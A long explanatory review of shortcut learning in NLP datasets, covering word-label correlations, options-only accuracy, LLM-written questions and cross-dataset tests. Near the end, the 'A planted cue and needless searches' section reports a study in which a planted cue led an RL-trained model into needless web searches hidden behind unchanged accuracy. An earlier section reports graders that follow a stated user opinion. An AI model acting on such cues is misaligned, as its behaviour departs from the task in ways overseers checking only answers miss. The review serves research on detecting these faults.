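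A high $z$ is strong evidence that a clue exists, but the clue may be of little use. A word has a $z$ of 9.2 if 35% of the 1,600 options containing it are correct, or if 27% of 40,000 are. In the second case, choosing options that contain the word barely improves on guessing. The number of flagged words doesn't measure harm well either. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of commonsense statements, reports that 83 of 3,852 words fail the test but considers them too infrequent to matter.

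*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) applied the test to RACE, the collection of Chinese school exams. The words most associated with correct options were "and" (23.6), "above" and "may" (both 20.7), "b" (16.5), "c" (13.5) and "might" (10.5). Several of these probably come from options such as "all of the above" and "both B and C", which teachers have little reason to write unless they are true. "May" and "might" could come from teachers wording the right option cautiously so that nobody can dispute it.

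(Their paper prints the formula without subtracting $p_0$, which would turn the example's 4.6 into 16.2. This looks like a misprint. They report 4.9 for "the" in another dataset, ReClor, and the printed version could give a value that low only if "the" occurred in no more than 72 options.)

Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how writers produce such patterns. Take a task with two labels and a word that, without any bias, would be equally common with both. Whenever a writer thinks of an example that combines the word with the less natural label, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. For every example that survives with the favoured label, $1-r$ survive with the other, so the favoured label's share is

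$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the word occurs with the favoured label two-thirds of the time. The same reasoning for four options gives $1/(4-3r)$, so the example word's 35% would mean that writers had discarded it from about 38% of the wrong options where it might have appeared. Neither formula depends on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same writers leaves the bias unchanged and gives a model more examples to learn it from.

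Models learn these associations. Gardner and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on SNLI by giving it single words instead of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the high-scoring words than with the low-scoring ones. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. A single word is an unusual input, so these figures may not apply to words within sentences.

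### When is a correlation a fault?

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing" to show how demanding the assumption behind the test is. Happy and unhappy reviewers would both have to use negation exactly half the time for no part of such a sentence to carry information about the reviewer's opinion. Happy reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". People don't write this way, so with enough data nearly every word would fail the test, including words that fail because of their meaning.

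Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that it is arbitrary to balance only single words. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". Removing the correlations between word pairs and labels as well, then those of triples and so on, would eventually leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models should learn some correlations because they reflect real knowledge, such as the fact that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

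Gardner and colleagues don't deny that "amazing" helps to sort film reviews. They argue that a model relying on it has learned how reviewers tend to use the word, and that using this knowledge doesn't test whether the model can work out what a sentence means. Their standard is reasonable for a test of understanding, but it gives a dataset builder no way to decide which of several hundred flagged words to worry about.

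Eisenstein's more practical criterion is whether changing the word would change the correct label. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" will predict praise, but replacing it with "movie" doesn't change the opinion. Such a correlation can vanish or reverse among other reviewers. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does change the opinion, so the correlation between "amazing" and praise will hold up better. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that affect it without determining it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

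By this criterion, the clues in a school exam differ in kind. Padding out an option doesn't make it true, so the length of an option is purely an artefact. Changing "might" to "will" can make a true statement false, so part of that word's high score in RACE may be legitimate. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so someone who knows the task has to judge.

### Answering from the options alone

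A more direct check is to hide the question and see how often a model still picks the right option. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to answer this way. They trained it on each dataset's training set where one existed, and otherwise on half of the test set, then measured its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the model closed.

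| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (choosing the ending of a short text) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag (the test GoldenSwag was meant to improve) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, second version (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the image hidden too) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
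| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options alone. Fine-tuning it on MMLU-Pro's own options raised the score by 18 points, though part of that gain may just come from practice at an unusual task. Chandak and colleagues point out that, as with other partial-input tests, a model may still use the question when it has one.

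One common clue is an option that differs from the rest. Turner and Kurzeja found in 2025 that this pattern was enough to answer many questions in the original TruthfulQA, and its makers responded with a second version that has only one wrong option per question. The 83% in the table is for that new version. Carelessly chosen wrong answers can also make the right one stand out. One science question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

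Professional exam questions can also contain clues to their answers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial commission had published for candidates for appellate judgeships. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly when shown only the options. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight random orderings of the options, while random guessing should achieve that on fewer than one.

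A model can also beat 25% without any such clue, by favouring one position. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, because A is the right answer more than a quarter of the time. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options then averages exactly 25%, however often it picks A, so any score above that must come from the content.

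The content that helped was more than copied law. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. The search found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of the questions, and that option was correct only 65% of the time. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option mentions "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one "various everyday transactions". Only the first is the civil code's wording, so someone who knows the code can choose between them without seeing the question. On LEXam, another set of law exams, the models scored no better than chance. Its options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

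### Is answering without the question a skill?

The Ukrainian example suggests a different reading of these results. A candidate who rejects "various everyday transactions" because no statute uses the phrase is applying legal knowledge, which the exam is meant to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 large language models the answer options without the questions from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science. All of the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed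 the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered incorrectly.

If models can work out the question from the answer options and then answer it, options-only accuracy overstates the number of shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that accounts for this. The tool counts a question as having a shortcut only if strong models choose the right answer from the options alone and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, this rule cut the share of questions counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6%.

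The argument is persuasive for cases like the legal one, but the matching figures are weaker evidence than they look. A model that picks the right option for a poor reason can still use that option to guess the question. A high match rate among correct answers would then result from choosing correctly rather than cause it. The written reasoning also may not have produced the answer, although it passed several standard checks.

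Another possible explanation is that the model remembers the question when it sees the options, since the BenchMarker audit found 47% of TruthfulQA and 45% of MMLU online. Balepur and colleagues report that no guess was identical to the original question, but a model could remember a question without reproducing it word for word. The 6% figure, on the other hand, may be too high, because it counts a lucky guess at the answer as a shortcut when the model guesses the wrong question.

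Ovcharov's results support the view that knowledge matters, at least for the strongest models. He tested 18 models on 8,128 of the questions, chosen because Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't reliably guess them. After the correction for position, GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points above, while 14 of the 18 models scored within about 3 points of chance. He looked for signs that the models had memorized the published questions and found none.

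The same defence is less convincing for the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, which gained its extra points from seeing more of the same dataset's options. Chandak and colleagues found that even small models of an older type could learn to beat chance. This looks more like learning patterns in the dataset than working out hidden questions. Which explanation is right matters less for training, since the example does little to reward reading the question either way. It does affect what the model learns, because legal knowledge is useful on another law exam and a preference for the option that isn't kitchen equipment is not.

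### Questions written by language models

Language models now write many of the questions and wrong options that people used to write, and their writing has recurring patterns too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats Gururangan and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs written by language models. Classifiers given only the second sentence again did far better than chance. Those trained on one language model's sentences also worked much better on sentences by other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI. This suggests that the models share patterns. If so, mixing data from several models would dilute the clues less than hiring more people does.

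The options-only results suggest the same thing. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This should have made guessing much harder, but Chandak and colleagues' model, shown only the options, scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (41%) than on MMLU (39%). It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options. These datasets also differ in other ways, so the use of a language model may not explain all of the difference in scores.

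Some of the added options are bad. Using an auditing tool, Balepur and colleagues estimated that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is marked as wrong, so a model trained on that question would be penalized for choosing a correct answer.

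Language models also place the right answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that accept images write questions about pictures. Llama models often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models used D too rarely. When they were asked for four answers without letters, they put the right one nearer the front of the list.

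The position of the right answer seems to be partly settled before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations at the end of the question, and it predicted this position better than always guessing the most common one. They then altered those activations in a small Llama model while it wrote questions whose answer would otherwise have been A. At the best setting, this moved the answer to B in about 22% of cases.

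Asking models to spread the correct answers evenly across positions worked well for the larger models and the reasoning models, but less well for the small ones. Shuffling the options afterwards is easier and removes the position clue whichever model wrote them. Shuffling doesn't remove clues in the wording, though, and an option such as "both B and C" has to be rewritten when the letters change.

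## Why does training favour a shortcut over reading?

Models often learn to use the clues described so far, even though they could ignore them and read the passage. Experiments that control which questions can be answered with a shortcut suggest that models learn shortcuts sooner than reading, and that their remaining errors may then provide too little training signal for them to learn to read.

### The same question with and without a shortcut

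*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of SQuAD questions that differ mainly in whether a shortcut works. (This Lai is not the one who led the work on RACE.)

For one set of pairs, the researchers reworded questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" by machine-translating them from English to German to Chinese and back to English. They kept a question only if it shared at most a quarter of its content words with the sentence containing the answer. One example is "When did Luther graduate?" In the hard version, the passage gives both 1501, when Luther entered university, and 1506, when he "received his master's degree", so a model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so a model can pick the only date.

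For the other set, they chose questions that shared at least three-quarters of their content words with the answer sentence, and reworded that sentence instead. The hard version contains only the reworded sentence. The shortcut version contains both the original and the reworded sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words. The two sets have 6,306 and 7,562 training pairs.

Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs from each set by hand. Of the 80 questions, 76 were answerable. Recognizing a paraphrase was necessary for 30 of the 36 answerable hard questions, and the shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut questions. Some paraphrases are poor, though. For the question "Why do these defections occur?", the translation software mistranslated the passage's "defections" as "errors", so a model has to match those two words to answer the hard version.

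They then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures containing 0 to 90% shortcut questions. For the Luther type of question, BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard test questions after training only on hard questions, and 55 after training on 90% shortcut questions. Its score on shortcut test questions changed little. BERT did better overall, but its score on hard questions also fell as the share of shortcuts rose. Both models showed the same pattern on the other set.

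The training set stayed the same size, so the 90% mixture contained only about 630 hard questions instead of 6,306. Some of BiDAF's 14-point drop may come from having fewer hard questions to learn from. Separating the two effects would require training a model on those 630 questions alone.

### Training only on first-sentence answers

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage with models trained on a random sample of the same size. It also tested two variants of the first-sentence set, one with each passage cut to its first sentence and one with each passage's sentences shuffled. The table gives F1 on the ordinary SQuAD development set. XLNet, a model from the same period as BERT, represents the positions of words relative to each other.

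| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 questions | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| 28,263 with first-sentence answers | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same, passages cut to the first sentence | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

BERT scored 48 points lower than with the random sample, and the amount of data can't explain the drop. The last row uses the same questions and answers as the third row, but shuffling the sentences more than doubled BERT's score. BERT could therefore learn from these questions to find answers anywhere in a passage. It failed to do so without the shuffling only because the answers were always in the same place.

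The model trained on first-sentence answers still read the first sentence, but it had learned to disregard the rest of the passage. It scored 85.8 on test questions with first-sentence answers and 12.1 on the others. To get 85.8, it had to pick the right words within the first sentence.

BERT's score dropped less when the training answers came from a later sentence. It scored 43.1 when all the answers were in the second sentence, 58.0 for the fourth, and 66.7 for the fifth or later, even though those training sets were smaller. Sentences vary in length, so the fourth sentence starts at a different word in each passage and is harder to locate by counting words. BiDAF scored below 26 in all these cases.

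In ordinary SQuAD, about 32% of the training answers are in the first sentence of the passage. BERT trained on the full set scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others, so this natural imbalance did no visible harm.

### What the model learns first

To see whether shortcuts are easier to learn, Lai and colleagues trained BERT on one version of their questions at a time. On the Luther type, BERT reached 90% F1 on its training data after about 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the hard version. They also masked some of the units in BERT's last hidden layer so that only the rest could influence the answer. To reach 91%, BERT needed 96 units on the shortcut version and 384 on the hard one.

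Masking the last layer only roughly approximates using a smaller model, since the rest of BERT stays intact. The shortcut passages are also shorter and contain no competing dates or names, so a model that read them would probably learn them faster too. The experiment therefore shows that the shortcut questions are easier, but doesn't prove that BERT used the shortcut to answer them.

Training on mixtures gives a better idea of what the model learns first. When 10% of the questions had a shortcut, BiDAF at first improved much faster on the shortcut test questions. The gap between the two test scores reached 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the score on hard questions rose above 60. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF quickly reached about 85 on the shortcut test, and its score on hard questions barely changed over the next 800 steps.

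Lai and colleagues guess that a model that has learned the shortcut gets so few questions wrong that the remaining errors do little to make it learn anything else. The cross-entropy loss gives this some support. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on shortcut questions and 0.3 on hard ones. In a set of 100 questions, the hard ones contribute about 108 to the total loss if there are 90 of them, and about 12 if there are 10.

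Even so, those 12 are more than the 9.5 from the 90 shortcut questions. Progress on hard questions still lowers the loss, but much less than before. A model can also lower the loss by memorizing the answers to a few hard questions, which doesn't help with new ones.

### When several shortcuts work at once

A real dataset usually allows more than one shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues wanted to know which one a model learns if all of them work. They defined three for extractive question answering:

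- Position: the answer is in the first sentence.
- Word matching: the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Answer type: the passage contains only one name, date or other entity of the right type.

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, which share a design but differ in pre-training, on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions for which all three shortcuts work. They then tested the models on questions for which only one shortcut works. The training data doesn't favour any shortcut over the others or over reading, so any preference must come from the model and the way it learns.

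The models relied most on the position shortcut in every case. Their test scores on questions where only position worked rose sharply during the first few hundred steps and stayed above their scores on questions where only word matching or only answer type worked. They also did better on those two kinds of question than on questions where no shortcut worked, so they had learned a mixture of all three.

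For multiple choice, Shinoda and colleagues studied two shortcuts in RACE and ReClor, a dataset of logical-reasoning questions. One was to choose the option containing the word with the highest z-statistic, which measures how strongly a word is tied to correct options. In RACE, that word is "and". The other, lexical overlap, was to choose the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. The models relied more on lexical overlap early in training, but more on the single word by the end. The researchers suggest that BERT-like models can already compare words across a text before fine-tuning, but need hundreds of steps to learn that "and" is associated with correct options in a particular dataset.

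They also altered the models' parameters slightly in two random directions and examined how the loss changed. Around models that used the preferred shortcuts, the loss was lower and the region of low loss was wider, which would make such solutions easier to find in training. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two random directions are a tiny sample of the possible changes to a model with over 100 million parameters.

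The comparison covers only shortcuts that the researchers chose in advance. RoBERTa did better than BERT on extractive questions where none of the three shortcuts worked. It may have learned more about reading or found a shortcut the researchers hadn't chosen.

### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

A model's final test score doesn't show how much data it needed to reach that score. To quantify this, Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length, the smallest number of bits needed to communicate a dataset's answers to someone who already has the questions. They estimated it using online coding, following Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

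Suppose that Alice has the questions and answers and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers in blocks. For the first block, she and Bob have no trained model, so she uses a code that treats all possible answers as equally likely. They then each train an identical model on the answers sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. An answer to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 2 bits for 0.25. They retrain after each block, using all the answers sent up to that point. The total is

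$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_b(a_j \mid q_j)}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible answers to each question, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $p_b(a_j \mid q_j)$ is the probability of answer $a_j$ to question $q_j$ according to the model trained on all the blocks before block $b$. Alice never has to send the model, because Bob can train the same one.

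For example, suppose 100 four-choice questions are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits. If the dataset has an easy shortcut, the model might give the right answers a probability of 0.5 after 10 examples and 0.8 after 40. The remaining blocks take 30 × 1 = 30 bits and 60 × 0.32 = 19 bits, for a total of 69. On a dataset without the shortcut, the model might still be guessing after 10 examples and reach 0.5 only after 40. The remaining blocks then take 60 bits each, for a total of 140. Both models could be equally accurate after training on all 100 questions, but the one with the shorter code needed fewer examples.

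The table gives the results for datasets in which only one of the shortcuts works, in thousands of bits.

| Dataset (number of questions) | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (1,400) | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions (4,000) | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
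| RACE (3,000) | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor (300) | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Description lengths are comparable only for the same dataset and model, since the total grows with the number of questions. Perez, Kiela and Cho likewise interpret them only relative to others from the same learning algorithm in *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021).

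The difference is clearest in RACE. Sending 3,000 four-choice answers without a model takes 6,000 bits. When the single-word shortcut works, BERT cuts this to 520 bits, or about 0.17 bits per question. When the lexical-overlap shortcut works, BERT still needs about 1.4 bits per question. In ReClor, the overlap shortcut only lets BERT cut the code for 300 answers from 600 bits to 550. In Natural Questions, the code is about half as long with the position shortcut as with either of the other two.

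The results on SQuAD are less clear. For BERT, the code for position is only about 6% shorter than the one for word matching. For RoBERTa, word matching has the shorter code, yet RoBERTa still preferred position when all three shortcuts worked. In multiple choice, models also learned lexical overlap first even though it has the longer code. Description length is summed over the whole dataset, so it is a fair guide to which shortcut a model ends up preferring but a poor guide to which one it learns first.

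A code can also be long because the answers are hard to predict even after training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract this part:

$$\text{EDL} = L - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss, in bits, on new ones. If the final model's loss is 0.2 bits per new question in both versions of the 100-question example, the excess is 49 bits with the shortcut and 120 without it. For random answers the excess is close to zero, because nothing the model could learn would help with new examples. Shinoda and colleagues didn't make this correction, so some of the differences in their table may come from questions that stay difficult whatever the model learns.

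### How many counterexamples are enough?

One possible remedy is to add anti-shortcut examples, questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of these examples from 0 to 100% in training sets of 5,000 questions for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE, then compared BERT's scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut test questions. The scores became equal at a share of 70% for the position shortcut, 80% for the single-word shortcut and 90% for the lexical-overlap shortcut. Raising the share further lowered the score on shortcut questions. For word matching and answer type, BERT did better on shortcut questions at almost every share.

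They conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples. This is surprising, since one might expect an attractive shortcut to need more. They report that earlier work by Lovering and colleagues on simple grammatical tasks did find that easier shortcuts need more. However, that work measured how many counterexamples a model needed to make few errors on them, not when the two scores became equal.

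The shares may reflect chance more than learning. With four options, random guessing fails on about three-quarters of the questions, so a shortcut remains informative until it fails that often. That threshold is close to the 0.8 for the single word. A similar argument applies to position, since several sentences in a paragraph could contain the answer. In ordinary SQuAD, 68% of the answers are outside the first sentence, and Ko and colleagues found equal scores there too, with a much larger training set.

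The persistent gap for word matching and answer type is also ambiguous. Even a careful reader finds a question easier when it repeats the passage's wording, or when the passage contains only one name or date of the kind it asks for. A gap could therefore remain for these two shortcuts even if the model relied entirely on reading, whereas equal scores are a reasonable goal for position. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that countering these two shortcuts may require changing the training method as well as the data.

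### Larger models and stronger cues

The studies so far used models no larger than a few hundred million parameters, but the same problem occurs in larger ones. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. After each solution, they added a made-up comment in which a user said it was correct, said it was incorrect, or was unsure.

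They varied how well the opinion predicted the right judgement. In the balanced training set, half of the wrong solutions and half of the right ones came with the opinion "incorrect", so it gave no clue. In the other two sets, "incorrect" accompanied 75% of wrong solutions and 25% of right ones, or 95% and 5%. Only the opinions changed, so the models had the same amount of maths to learn from in each set. This avoids the difficulty with the 630 hard questions in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

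The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On tests that reversed the pattern of opinions in training, the average score was 0.783 for balanced training, 0.585 at 75% and 0.077 at 95%. These scores exaggerate the fall, because the tests became more misleading as the training data became less balanced. On a test with uninformative opinions, models trained at 95% scored 0.583, compared with 0.788 for models trained on balanced data.

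Another test measured how well the models had learned to grade maths. When every solution came with the "unsure" opinion, which couldn't help or mislead them, they scored 0.782 after balanced training, 0.788 after training at 75% and 0.673 after training at 95%. Without any fine-tuning, they scored 0.606. The models trained at 75% therefore learned to grade as well as those trained without the shortcut, though they also used the opinion. Those trained at 95% learned much less about grading. This fits Lai and colleagues' guess that a sufficiently reliable shortcut removes most of the pressure to learn the real task.

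Matton and colleagues also derive how much weight an ideal model would give the opinion. If the opinion depends only on whether the solution is right, and the model fits the training data perfectly, then

$$\text{log-odds}(\text{right} \mid \text{solution}, s) = \text{log-odds}(\text{right} \mid \text{solution}) + \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})}$$

where $s$ is the opinion. Take a solution that looks 80% likely to be right, which means odds of 4 to 1. In the 95% data, the opinion "incorrect" is 19 times as common with wrong solutions as with right ones. It therefore cuts the odds to 4/19, or a probability of 17%, and the model should call the solution wrong. In the 75% data, the opinion only divides the odds by three, so the probability falls to 57%.

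Using the opinion gives the lowest expected loss on data like the training data, so it isn't a failure of training here. The opinion helps only to the extent that the model is unsure how to grade the solution itself. This is another reason to expect shortcuts to have the most influence early in training, when the model is still bad at the real task.

The models also tended to follow the stated opinion before any fine-tuning. On the reversed 95% test they scored 0.113, and fine-tuning on balanced opinions raised the score to 0.791. Training data can therefore teach a model a new shortcut and also remove one it already uses.

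### A planted cue and needless searches

A shortcut can also affect the steps a model takes before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer.

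The training set contained 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. The researchers added a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index. In the test, they put the same cue on maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model searched the web on 0.9% of problems without the label and 40.1% with it. On the harder DeepMath problems, the label raised the rate from 2.7% to 22.6%.

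These searches did little damage to the answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly notice. The training data gave the model no reason to avoid the habit either, because the cue never appeared on a maths problem. (In a further experiment, a penalty for each unnecessary search or use of Python almost eliminated it.)

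Yang and colleagues tested the reverse cue by adding labels suggesting Python code to the maths problems in training. The model made few extra Python calls on factual questions. The largest increase on Natural Questions was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for a model trained without the cue.

They attribute this to the model having learned to do the factual task but not the maths. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while on maths it stayed between 45% and 50%. If a model hasn't learned to use Python successfully on maths problems, it has no successful behaviour to associate with a cue on those problems.

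Alternatively, the code labels might have been weak cues, so the researchers swapped the labels between the two tasks. Code labels on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model learned that task well. Search labels on the maths problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. The researchers conclude that learning the task makes the shortcut possible, and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes it much stronger.

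The swapped cues are good evidence that meaning matters. The evidence about competence is weaker, because maths was the only task the model failed to learn, and it differs from the factual task in other ways. A better test would be to train a model until it could solve the maths problems with Python, and then check whether the code labels started to work.

Yang and colleagues also varied how often one of the cues, an instruction about how to format the answer, appeared with questions that called for search. With the cue, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but did not rise at 70%. They describe this as a threshold. Matton and colleagues found a clear effect at 75%, and their formula predicts a gradual increase instead. The two studies use different tasks and training methods, and the apparent threshold comes from a single 30-step training run at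 each level. It would therefore be risky to assume that a shortcut is harmless if it works on 70% or fewer of the training questions.

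## Does a model trained on one dataset do well on another?

A shortcut that works on one dataset should fail on another whose questions don't allow it, so researchers often run out-of-distribution tests. Sen and Saffari tested every pairing of their five datasets. The table shows F1 scores, with one row for each BERT model and one column for each test set. The last row, which is not from their paper, gives the approximate score of a program that declines every question.

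| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | **75.6** | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | **58.7** | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | **73.5** | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | **33.3** | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | **60.1** |
| Declining everything | 50.1 | at least 22 | about 25 | about 20 | about 10 |

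On every test set, the model trained on the matching dataset beats the next best model by 12 to 25 points. The model trained on SQuAD scores 75.6 on the SQuAD test set and 41.1 on NewsQA.

Some of the other scores mean very little. The models trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA score between 49.8 and 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0, about what a model would get by declining to answer every question. The same is true of all the QuAC scores except that of the model trained on QuAC. Sen and Saffari note that models trained on other datasets reach 53.5 on SQuAD but only 21.6 on QuAC, and suggest that some test sets are easier than others. Most of that difference could come from SQuAD 2.0's larger share of unanswerable questions, which also explains why the QuAC model seems to do better on SQuAD (39.4) than on QuAC (33.3).

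A model can score near 50 without declining every question. The Natural Questions model could get its 53.5 by declining 95% of the unanswerable questions and scoring 12 on the answerable ones, or by declining only 37% and scoring 70. In the first case it would be nearly useless, while in the second it would handle answerable questions decently but try to answer too many of the others.

The SQuAD model scored 41.1 on NewsQA, where declining to answer every question would earn only about 10. This is better evidence that some of what the model learned carried over. The TriviaQA model scored 10.5 on the same test, which is too close to that baseline to be evidence of carryover.

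### Questions that repeat the passage

Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models got each question right. Over half of the questions in the SQuAD and Natural Questions test sets had correct answers from at least three models. QuAC and NewsQA had more questions that at most one model got right.

They then compared this count with lexical overlap, the fraction of the question's words that also appear in the passage. When overlap was high, more models found the answers to answerable questions, but fewer declined to answer the unanswerable ones. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues' question about the unnamed whaling treaty, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", is unanswerable. At least six of its eight words appear in the passage, so its overlap is at least 0.75.

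A model would show both trends if it simply answered when the passage contained the question's words and declined otherwise. In each case, four of the five models were trained on other datasets, so such a rule would also have to carry over between datasets. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a person would also find it easier to locate an answer when the passage repeats the question, and easier to reject a question that has little to do with the passage. The experiments by Lai and colleagues are a better test of whether models depend on matching words, because they varied the wording of the same question or passage.

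### What the two datasets have in common

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) compared ten datasets without unanswerable questions. They trained BERT and an older model on 75,000 examples from each large dataset, so differences in size couldn't explain the results. On average, the best model trained on another dataset scored 31.5% lower than one trained on the target dataset. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT on some of the test sets. SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with Google search snippets.

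| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Best other training set | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 78.0 | NewsQA | 60.4 |
| NewsQA | 46.0 | SQuAD 1.1 | 31.8 |
| TriviaQA with Google snippets | 60.7 | SearchQA | 53.2 |
| SearchQA | 52.2 | TriviaQA with Google snippets | 39.2 |
| HotpotQA | 24.2 | SQuAD 1.1 | 11.8 |
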